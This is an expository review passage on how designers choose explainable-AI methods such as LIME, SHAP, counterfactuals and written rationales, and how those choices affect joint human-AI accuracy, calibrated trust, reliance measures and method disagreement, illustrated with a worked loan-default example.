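# Choosing an explanation method for AI-assisted decisions: effects on joint accuracy and calibrated trust

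## Explanation types, joint accuracy and calibrated trust

An explanation method produces information about why an AI model gave a particular output. Designers add these methods to systems that advise people, such as software that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a hotel review is fake. A person sees the model's prediction, and perhaps an explanation of it, and then decides. The field that studies these methods is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

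*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) draws on more than 50 earlier surveys to classify the many explanation methods. Researchers disagree about how a designer should choose among them. Some would rank the methods by scores for the quality of their output, others would match the method to the user's question and task, and a third group would test the candidates on the real task. A fourth group thinks designers should put their effort into other parts of the system. The disagreement depends largely on whether the choice of method changes how accurately people decide with the AI and how well they judge when to follow it.

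### What a loan officer would see

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of $15,000. She earns $42,000 a year, spends 38% of her income on existing debts, missed two payments in the past year and has held the same job for six years. The bank's model estimates a 68% chance that she will default and, because that is above 50%, predicts default. A loan officer reads the prediction and approves or refuses the loan. An officer who sees only the prediction is in what experimenters call the prediction-only condition, the usual comparison group for any explanation.

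A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number showing how much it contributed to the prediction. The officer might see that the applicant's debts added 21 percentage points to the risk, the missed payments 16, the size of the loan 5 and her income 2, while her steady job took off 6. Designers usually highlight the influential words in a text, and for an image they draw a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction.

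The two best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP assigns each feature the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. That average is slow to compute exactly, so one version, kernel SHAP, estimates it with a weighted linear regression.

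SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction. If the average is 30%, the five contributions above sum to 38 points and bring this applicant to 68%. LIME's coefficients need not add up in this way, and the two methods can disagree about the same application.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. The officer might read about a borrower who earned $40,000, spent 36% of it on debts, had also missed two payments, borrowed $14,000 and defaulted after fourteen months. She has to judge for herself how closely this borrower resembles the applicant and whether one case is much evidence.

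A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. If this applicant's debts took 25% of her income instead of 38%, and everything else stayed the same, the model would put the risk at 47% and predict repayment. The applicant could act on that information. The officer learns that the prediction depends on the debt figure, which she may want to check.

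A written rationale gives the reasons in ordinary sentences, now usually written by a large language model. It might read: "The applicant already commits more than a third of her income to debt and has recently missed payments. Her steady job counts in her favour but does not offset the strain of another loan." Such a text can be fluent but low in faithfulness, meaning that it poorly describes what the model computed, and readers may not notice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long text explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

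All four are local explanations in Schwalbe and Finzel's terms, because each explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's logic as a whole, for example by ranking the features that matter most across all applicants.

The bank could also skip explanations and show a plain confidence score, such as "default, 68%". The score gives no reasons, but if roughly 68 of every 100 applicants with that score default, it shows the officer that this is a fairly close call. In its account of earlier research, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that simple confidence indicators show some promise for helping people calibrate their reliance, and calls the evidence on explanations inconclusive. A confidence score is also easy to display, so it is a natural alternative to any explanation method.

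### Joint accuracy and complementary performance

Joint accuracy is the share of cases that the person decides correctly when given the AI's advice. To measure it, experimenters need cases with a known answer, such as old loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on.

Whether a joint accuracy is good depends on what it is set against. Comparison with the prediction-only condition isolates the effect of the explanation. A harder test is complementary performance, which means joint accuracy above that of both the person alone and the AI alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, write the condition as

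P(person with AI) > max( P(person), P(AI) )

where P stands for performance. An explanation can pass the first test and fail this one. If the model is right on 80% of applications and the officer on 70%, she can reach 80% by copying the model every time, with no explanation and no thought. To get beyond 80% she has to overrule the model on some of the applications that it gets wrong, without overruling it too often on the ones that it gets right.

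Whether she can do that depends partly on what kind of errors the model makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn to recognise, from random ones. If all the errors are random and undetectable, the officer does best to follow whichever is better on average, herself or the model, and case-by-case judgement only adds noise. If the model regularly misjudges, say, people who have just moved from another country, an officer who knows this can contribute.

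### Trust and reliance

Much of the research asks people whether they trust the AI. The answer is a different thing from what they do with its advice.

The standard account of trust comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which predates today's AI advisers and dealt with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. People may also rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues describe a customer who distrusts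 her bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is her best option, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

Researchers measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions. Schemmer and colleagues' questionnaire had four items, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. Such answers predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The scores therefore account for about 18% of the variance in behaviour, so a designer who knows only that users report more trust can predict rather little about what they will do.

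The goal is calibrated trust rather than more trust. Lee and See describe calibrated trust as trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. Their examples are pilots who let an autopilot fly an Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not notice for 24 hours that a faulty navigation system was taking them off course. Distrust falls short of the system's capability and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023), who surveyed attempts to measure calibration, describe it as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is.

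Trust that matches capability only on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of the system, or to particular moments, rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose the bank's model is right on 90% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, and two thirds of applicants are salaried, so it is right on 80% overall. An officer who treats every prediction as 80% reliable has perfectly calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but she overtrusts it on every self-employed applicant and undertrusts it on every salaried one.

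Explanations might help or do harm here. According to Lee and See, people base their trust on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Feature attributions and written rationales mostly supply process information. Lee and See also say that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and these seem capable of the task. An explanation that makes a model look sensible could therefore raise trust in cases where the model is wrong.

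### Two ratios for reliance

Appropriate reliance, the behaviour that calibrated trust should produce, means following correct advice and overruling wrong advice. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. The definition is not quite settled. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) also describe appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate, but add that this more precisely means where it is more accurate than people. Under that definition, an officer can rely appropriately on advice that turns out to be wrong.

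Counting how often people's final answers match correct advice does not measure appropriate reliance well, because they may have reached the same answer without help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person answer before and after seeing the advice, and exclude cases in which the first answer matches the advice. They use two ratios to describe the remaining cases.

Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one) ÷ (all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice)

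Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person keeps a correct first answer against the AI's wrong one) ÷ (all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice)

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Relative AI reliance falls with underreliance and relative self-reliance falls with overreliance.

In an example with 100 loan applications, the AI is right on 80 and the loan officer alone is right on 70. Her first answer is wrong in 22 of the 80 cases the AI gets right, and right in 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. Both are right in the other 58 cases the AI gets right and both are wrong in the remaining 8, and she keeps her first answer in all of these.

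With explanation A, the officer switches to the correct advice in 18 of the 22 cases and keeps her own correct answer despite wrong advice in 6 of the 12. She decides 58 + 18 + 6 = 82 applications correctly. With explanation B, she switches in 21 of the 22 but keeps her correct answer in only 2 of the 12, which gives 58 + 21 + 2 = 81. Joint accuracy is nearly the same with both explanations, and both reach complementary performance. But relative self-reliance is 0.50 with A and 0.17 with B, because with B she gives up ten correct answers to follow wrong advice.

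Even when the totals are nearly the same, the mix of errors matters if the two kinds have different consequences or if the AI gets worse. Suppose the economy changes and the model is now right on only 60 applications in 100. The officer's initial error rate stays the same both on the cases the model gets right and on those it gets wrong, and so do her two ratios. Joint accuracy is then about 69% with explanation A and about 63% with B. Alone she would have scored between 67% and 68%, so she would do better without the system than with B. The one-point gap in the original test was not enough to predict this.

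Schemmer and colleagues also connect the ratios to complementary performance. The officer beats the AI if what she rescues from its wrong advice outweighs what she loses by refusing its correct advice:

relative self-reliance × 12 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 22

For A this is 6 against 4, and for B it is 2 against 1. They present the inequality as the general condition for complementary performance, but it compares the officer only with the AI. She must also beat her own unaided score, so her correct switches must outnumber her harmful ones. In the example they do, by 18 to 6 for A and 21 to 10 for B.

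In the same paper, they formally define appropriate reliance as yes-or-no, achieved whenever the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A and B both qualify by that definition, which is a good reason to report the two ratios as well as the yes-or-no result.

The method has two limitations. People who answer before seeing the advice may weigh it differently from people who see it at once, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may itself reduce overreliance and anchor people to their own view. The second ratio also rests on few cases. The example has twelve, so one more or one fewer changes the ratio by eight percentage points.

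In the paper's own 2023 experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Half also saw LIME highlighting on the influential words. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance did not differ reliably (71.9% without, 69.5% with). Mean trust on the questionnaire was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so the explanations appear to have changed behaviour but not trust. Across participants, higher trust went with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so raising trust would have increased one and reduced the other.

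Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without, again no reliable difference. The classifier was 86% accurate on its full data, but the experimenters chose the sixteen reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, because measuring self-reliance requires plenty of wrong advice. Joint accuracy in such an experiment is therefore not an estimate of joint accuracy in ordinary use.

Later experiments have come closer to the contrast between A and B. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared feature-based explanations, examples and a combination of the two. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when people saw examples than when they saw only features. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These intervals are too wide to give a precise size for either effect, but the directions match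 explanation B, with more correct switches and fewer correct refusals.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against reading this gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between correct and wrong advice. If a system is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise this kind of score.

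### How many measures the studies use

Few experiments report the same measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 in which people made decisions with AI advice. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies, all of which measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and not only questionnaires. These studies used 13 behavioural measures in total. Accuracy of the final decision was the most common (16 studies), followed by overreliance (13), relative AI reliance (10) and relative self-reliance (9). Underreliance, the rate of agreement with the AI and the rate of switching to its answer each appeared in 8 studies.

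The measures do not rank explanations in the same order. Here is what several of them give for the 100 loan applications.

| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | 82% | 81% |
| Final decisions that agree with the AI | 90% | 97% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, out of 34 first disagreements | 71% | 91% |
| Correct final decisions, out of 34 first disagreements | 71% | 68% |
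| Relative AI reliance | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A designer who wants people to use the system would choose B based on the second or third row, while one worried about blind acceptance would see the same rows as reasons to choose A.

The word "overreliance" can refer to several quantities. Raees and Papangelis sort the studies by three views of reliance. The traditional view, used in 10 studies, is based only on the advice and the final decision. The officer therefore overrelies whenever she ends up with the AI's wrong answer, including the 8 cases in which she was wrong to begin with. With explanation A, her overreliance is then 14 out of 20, or 70%. The view that follows Schemmer and colleagues, also used in 10 studies, includes only the cases in which she started out right, which gives 6 out of 12, or 50%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same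 6 cases by all first disagreements, which gives 18%. All three figures describe the same behaviour by the officer. The remaining view, used in 2 studies, is based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

More studies measured overreliance (13) than underreliance (8), which is also some reason for caution. An explanation so confusing that people ignored the AI altogether would score very well on measures of overreliance.

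The participants, AI advice and tasks also help explain why the review found results hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and only two recruited subject experts or regular users of such systems. Seven used simulated AI advice. Most tasks had a fixed correct answer that people could accept or reject. This format suits loan predictions but not open-ended text from a language model, for which Raees and Papangelis found measures of appropriate reliance largely undeveloped. These are the more careful studies, because the review excluded experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching.

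## Why designers find the choice hard

The bank in the loan example has dozens of explanation methods to choose from and little settled advice on how to choose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project where they had used one. The answers covered 40 methods, 16 of them feature attributions. Eighteen respondents (52.9%) had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 (47.1%) because it was popular. Ten (29.4%) cited rigorous research, and eight (23.5%) said they had not known which method to choose.

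Interview findings are similar. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who build or study systems that process text. They used SHAP and LIME most, yet 11 of the 15 did not find their methods sufficient. Some had trouble comparing explanations from different methods because they had no benchmark. Some also complained about unmaintained software packages. Ease of implementation is therefore a more reasonable basis for choosing a method than it seems, although a well-maintained package can still be the wrong choice for a loan officer.

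Both samples are small, and people who like explanation methods may have been more likely to take part. Of the 34 people surveyed, 26 found their method at least moderately helpful. But their most common aims were to understand data, build trust and debug models, and only four had evaluated their explanations with a user study. We can therefore learn from the answers how people choose, but little about whether another choice would have led to better decisions.

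### Many methods, sorted by technique

Researchers propose new explanation methods much more often than they run user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. A language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a small sample of 25. The count excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

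Surveys usually sort these methods by technique. Gradient-based methods use the model's internals to calculate how sharply the output changes as each input changes. Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME and kernel SHAP, alter the inputs and observe how the output changes. The distinction matters to the bank's programmers because they cannot compute gradients for a model that a vendor keeps closed. But they cannot use it to determine which method would help a loan officer notice a wrong prediction.

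Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, calls this the missing link between method and task. She wants guides that start from the problem, such as debugging a model, supporting a decision or finding spurious correlations (patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere). Schwalbe and Finzel argue instead that designers need to know what traits methods can have before they can state their requirements properly, and they leave the analysis of particular uses out of their taxonomy. Both points seem partly right. A list of traits lets the bank rule out methods it cannot run, but several will be left.

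Chaszczewicz argues more broadly that research on explanation methods keeps following the same pattern. Researchers introduce a method with a simple demonstration, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests contradict each other, so nobody can say which version suits which task. Her best-known example is the saliency map. Until about 2017, researchers judged these heatmaps mostly by eye. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks and, in a separate check, trained networks on random labels. Most methods still produced heatmaps that looked much the same, even though the networks could no longer classify anything. Only two methods fully passed. Later work showed that a failure may come from the particular combination of method, network and task, so the 2018 result did not settle which methods to discard.

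The same problem occurs with methods for models that process graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Amara and colleagues (2022) compared many of these methods and built a decision tree that recommended one for each kind of explanation and measure of quality. When they tried the tree on a new dataset, the method that performed best was not one the tree recommended for any purpose.

Mathematical guarantees have not solved the problem either. SHAP values add up, as described earlier, and theorists call this property completeness. Chaszczewicz cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) that users of attribution methods with completeness and another property, linearity, cannot in general beat random guessing when they try to work out how to change a prediction or whether the model relies on a spurious feature. The result concerns models in general, so an attribution may still help with a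 particular simple model, but the designer needs a reason other than completeness to think so.

Chaszczewicz concludes that people should treat an explanation without task-specific guarantees as another black box. She wants researchers to develop a method for one real task and evaluate it on that task. Even this evaluation may not give a clear answer, since two trials with the same fraud analysts led to different conclusions after a small change in the set-up. Her three histories don't prove that no general-purpose method could exist, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who offers one.

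### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

A bank that applies two explanation methods to the same refusal may get two different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods gave conflicting explanations.

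The interviewees did not mind that the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP values are on different scales. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (features in both top-k lists) ÷ k

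Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only those with the same direction. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction. Two further measures compare the order of any set of features the user cares about.

Here is how this could look for the applicant with the $15,000 loan. The SHAP values are from earlier, and the LIME coefficients are invented. Each LIME coefficient describes the effect of a small increase in the feature, with all features on a common scale.

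| Feature | SHAP value (points) | SHAP rank | LIME coefficient | LIME rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts (38% of income) | +21 | 1 | +0.03 | 4 |
| Missed payments | +16 | 2 | +0.12 | 1 |
| Years in the same job | −6 | 3 | +0.05 | 3 |
| Size of loan | +5 | 4 | +0.08 | 2 |
| Income | +2 | 5 | −0.01 | 5 |

SHAP's top three features are debts, missed payments and job, while LIME's are missed payments, loan size and job. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only job has the same position in both lists and only missed payments has the same sign, so rank agreement and sign agreement are both 0.33. No feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. A loan officer who saw the SHAP list would probably check the debt figure, while one who saw the LIME list might suggest a smaller loan.

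Both lists can be correct. SHAP compares this applicant with the average applicant, while LIME describes how small changes to her own figures would affect the prediction. Suppose the predicted risk climbs steeply until debts reach 35% of income and then levels off. Her debts, at 38%, would then account for much of the difference between her predicted risk and the average applicant's, but a small change in them would hardly matter. Similarly, six years in a job could carry a much lower predicted risk than the average two, even if each further year raised it slightly.

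*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many attribution methods calculate different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. On this view, disagreement is informative only between methods that share settings, such as the baseline for comparison and the way of altering inputs. But if one method ranks the features differently on a second run with the same settings, that is a sign of instability, which Chaszczewicz notes researchers have found in both LIME and SHAP. The bank should therefore decide which quantity its officers need before it worries about whether two lists match.

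Krishna and colleagues measured how often six explanation methods disagreed: LIME, kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. They applied them to models ranging from logistic regression to image networks, using data on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more on the loan applicants, with 20 features, than on the defendants, with seven. They disagreed more still on the news articles, where most pairs of methods had the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and kernel SHAP shared about 95% of their top features when both treated large regions of the image as features. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels and disagreed severely, with a correlation of only 0.001 between the rankings of one pair. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the data and on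 what counts as a feature.

They then asked 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, to compare conflicting explanations of a prediction about a defendant. When kernel SHAP was one of the conflicting methods, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well an explanation fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because it favours explanations that make the model look sensible over ones that expose a flaw.

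Fourteen participants described how they had dealt with disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, and five offered no way to resolve the disagreements. Krishna and colleagues combine these groups to report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no solution, but some of the rules, such as ease of understanding and soundness of theory, were not wholly arbitrary. The more recent survey suggests that the difficulty persists, since 15 of the 34 respondents in 2026 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

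### Training models so that explanations agree

One response is to change the model until the choice of method matters less. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

training loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanations

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the model trains only for accuracy, and higher values give more weight to agreement. The disagreement term combines two correlations, one between the attribution scores and one between their ranks. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks to make two gradient-based methods agree more, and agreement also rose between methods not used in training. On a dataset of Californian house prices, LIME and a gradient-based method called SmoothGrad ordered 79% of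 feature pairs the same way, up from 56%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset.

Such agreement does not show that either explanation is right, because two methods can share a fault and the true contributions of the features are unknown in most applications. To check that consensus training had not made the explanations meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with the prediction. On the electricity data, LIME placed one of these in its top five for 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. This suggests that consensus training did not make LIME rank useless features highly more often, but it does not test whether the methods rank the useful ones correctly.

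Agreement also doesn't show that an explanation is useful. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether it helps people judge the models better. If both lists now put the applicant's debts first, the officer still has to work out whether the prediction is wrong. The matching lists might even make her more confident in a mistake. The bank would also have changed its model and given up some accuracy to settle a conflict that may have arisen only because the two lists were answers to different questions.

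### Three levels of evaluation

Designers also have to decide what counts as success. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a score that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains. The bank could score ten methods on thousands of old applications overnight. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or score. They also accept it for immature methods and where such experiments would be unethical.

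Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplified tasks. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, work out what change to a loan application would reverse the prediction, or predict the model's output from an application and its explanation (forward simulation). They are cheaper and easier to recruit than loan officers. But participants succeed at forward simulation by predicting the model's output even when it is wrong, so an explanation could make the task easy without helping anyone overrule a bad prediction.

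Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who will use it, on the real task or a shortened version of it. For the bank, this means loan officers deciding loan applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the method with explanations written by humans, which are a demanding baseline. This evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system's purpose directly, but it takes experts' time and careful design.

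The cheaper levels of evaluation would be useful to designers if their results predicted what happens in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which scores predict real use for which applications. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell would record how well people performed that task with that method. Statistical techniques like those used to recommend films could then suggest a method for a new task. Filling the table would be expensive because each cell needs its own experiment on a real application.

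Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still describe the levels as separate. Of the papers they sampled, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, about five times the share that included a user study. They propose that researchers treat each automated score as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts people's performance on a named task.

The bank's designers can find support for four answers to their question. Some researchers would score the candidate methods for properties such as faithfulness and stability, and take the one that scores best. Others would start with what the loan officer needs to know, and choose a type of explanation that provides it. A more expensive option is to let loan officers use the candidates on real applications and keep the method that leads to the best decisions. The most sceptical answer is that the bank would gain more by working on other parts of the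 system, such as how it displays confidence or when the officer sees the prediction.

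## The case for choosing by quality scores

A loan officer can use an explanation to catch a model's mistake only if the explanation is related to how the model made it. Suppose the model predicts default mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but the feature attribution ranks debts first. The officer checks the debt figure, finds it correct and refuses the loan. She might decide another case well by luck, but this explanation gave her no chance of spotting the model's reliance on postcode and no way of knowing that the ranking was misleading.

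Supporters of quality scores conclude that a designer should first find out which methods describe the model accurately, and that a computer can do most of the testing. A program can apply the same test to every method, and anyone can rerun it. A bank choosing among dozens of methods can't test them all with loan officers, so it needs a way to shorten the list.

An experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) shows how such a test can reveal a poor explanation. The researchers gave a set of reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. But its attention scores, which are weights inside the model that designers sometimes display as an explanation, gave the articles only 8.6% of the total,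 barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Anyone who read these scores as an explanation would have learnt almost nothing about what the model was doing, and the researchers didn't need a user study to find this out.

### How the tests work

A deletion test measures faithfulness. A program removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's prediction falls.

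For the applicant with the $15,000 loan, the program replaces her figures one at a time with the average applicant's, starting with the feature that supposedly raised her predicted risk of default the most and ending with the one that supposedly lowered it the most. It keeps earlier replacements in place and runs the model again after each new one. If the ranking is faithful, the predicted risk should fall quickly. For simplicity, we assume that each replacement changes the risk by exactly that feature's SHAP value.

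| Replacement | SHAP's order | Predicted risk | LIME's order | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68% | | 68% |
| 1 | Debts | 47% | Missed payments | 52% |
| 2 | Missed payments | 31% | Size of loan | 47% |
| 3 | Size of loan | 26% | Years in the same job | 53% |
| 4 | Income | 24% | Debts | 32% |
| 5 | Years in the same job | 30% | Income | 30% |

The average risk over the five replacements is 31.6% with SHAP's order and 42.8% with LIME's. Lower is better, so SHAP wins.

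This result depends partly on the choice of test. SHAP explains how the applicant differs from the average applicant, and the test replaces her figures with the average applicant's. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, report the criticism that deletion tests favour methods that use the same baseline internally. A test that changed each figure only slightly would probably have favoured LIME. Removal can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph full of black patches, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. One variant, ROAR, retrains the model after each removal to avoid this.

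A robustness test measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations. The program makes many tiny changes to the application, such as adding $100 to the applicant's income, and recomputes the explanation each time. One common score is the worst case it finds:

robustness score = largest value of (change in the explanation ÷ change in the input)

Low scores are good. If the $100 hardly moves the predicted risk but cuts the debts' contribution from 21 points to 9, the officer shouldn't read much into either number. But the score doesn't measure accuracy, so a method that printed the same list for every applicant would count as perfectly robust.

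A randomisation test can detect a method whose explanations do not depend on the model. It turns the 2018 check on saliency maps, in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' weights, into a score. The test randomises the model's weights one layer at a time, recomputes the explanation and calculates its rank correlation with the original. A correlation near 1 is a bad sign, because the explanation has stayed almost the same while the model has changed. Another version keeps the model unchanged and explains an output the model did not choose. This explanation should also differ from the original.

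### From scores to a choice

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) turn these tests into a selection procedure for climate scientists. The user decides which properties the task requires, scores each candidate method on them, and compares or ranks the results. Bommer and colleagues compute the scores with Quantus, an open-source library of evaluation metrics.

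Different metrics have different scales, so they convert each result into a skill score, which measures improvement over a random explanation. For metrics where 0 is perfect, the formula is

skill = 1 − (method's score ÷ random explanation's score)

In the loan example, a random order would average 45.2%, so SHAP's skill is 0.30 and LIME's is 0.05. No order of these five features could score higher than 0.30, so even the best possible skill can look low. Skill scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods on one model than for judging whether a method is good.

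Bommer and colleagues' worked example is a neural network that takes a map of simulated temperatures and predicts the decade it comes from. They wanted explanations that were robust, faithful, concise and sensitive to randomisation. All nine methods scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on robustness, so it did not help them choose. Methods that estimate how much each pixel contributed to the prediction scored better on faithfulness than methods that measure how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, but the sensitivity methods scored better on randomisation. They chose a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the prediction among the input pixels. They also advised running SmoothGrad alongside it, because SmoothGrad did well on the properties where their chosen method did poorly.

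So the scores narrowed the options, but the final choice depended on how much weight the researchers gave each property and which metric they used. One faithfulness metric gave every method a positive skill score, while another gave the sensitivity methods negative ones. When the researchers switched to a different type of network, faithfulness and randomisation results stayed broadly similar, but robustness and conciseness results did not. A bank would have to repeat the evaluation for its own model.

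A bank might find *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) more convenient, because it is a benchmark for tabular data. Three of its seven real datasets concern credit. Its first release has six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, and eleven metrics for faithfulness, stability (another name for robustness) and fairness (whether explanations are as good for minority groups as for the majority).

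Agarwal and colleagues also address a problem in earlier benchmarks, which used artificial data so that the correct explanation would be known. Suppose that in such a benchmark loan default depends only on debts, but debts are correlated with postcode. A model could predict default accurately from postcode, and an explanation that correctly named postcode would then score badly. OpenXAI generates artificial data with independent features, so an accurate model has to use the features that determine the outcome.

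*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) cites large comparisons from 2021 and 2024 in which no saliency method scored best on every metric, and metrics for the same property sometimes disagreed. Even so, most of the paper's own metrics come from Quantus.

### Do higher scores mean better human performance?

None of this involves a person making a decision. The designer needs to know whether a method that scores better also helps people more.

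*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay people. Participants saw photographs, each with an image classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some saw only this information, while others also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images with that label. The photographs came from ImageNet, which covers everyday objects and animals, or from a harder set of 120 dog breeds. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, partly because the researchers had altered some to fool it.

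| Shown with the label and confidence score | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM uses gradients from one of the network's last layers to mark broad regions of an image, and Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction. Both did well on the usual automatic scores at the time. Nguyen and colleagues calculated three such scores for each heatmap and compared them with how accurately people had judged that image. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on everyday images, which means the score accounted for about 5% of the variance in accuracy. Correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and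 for Extremal Perturbation on both sets.

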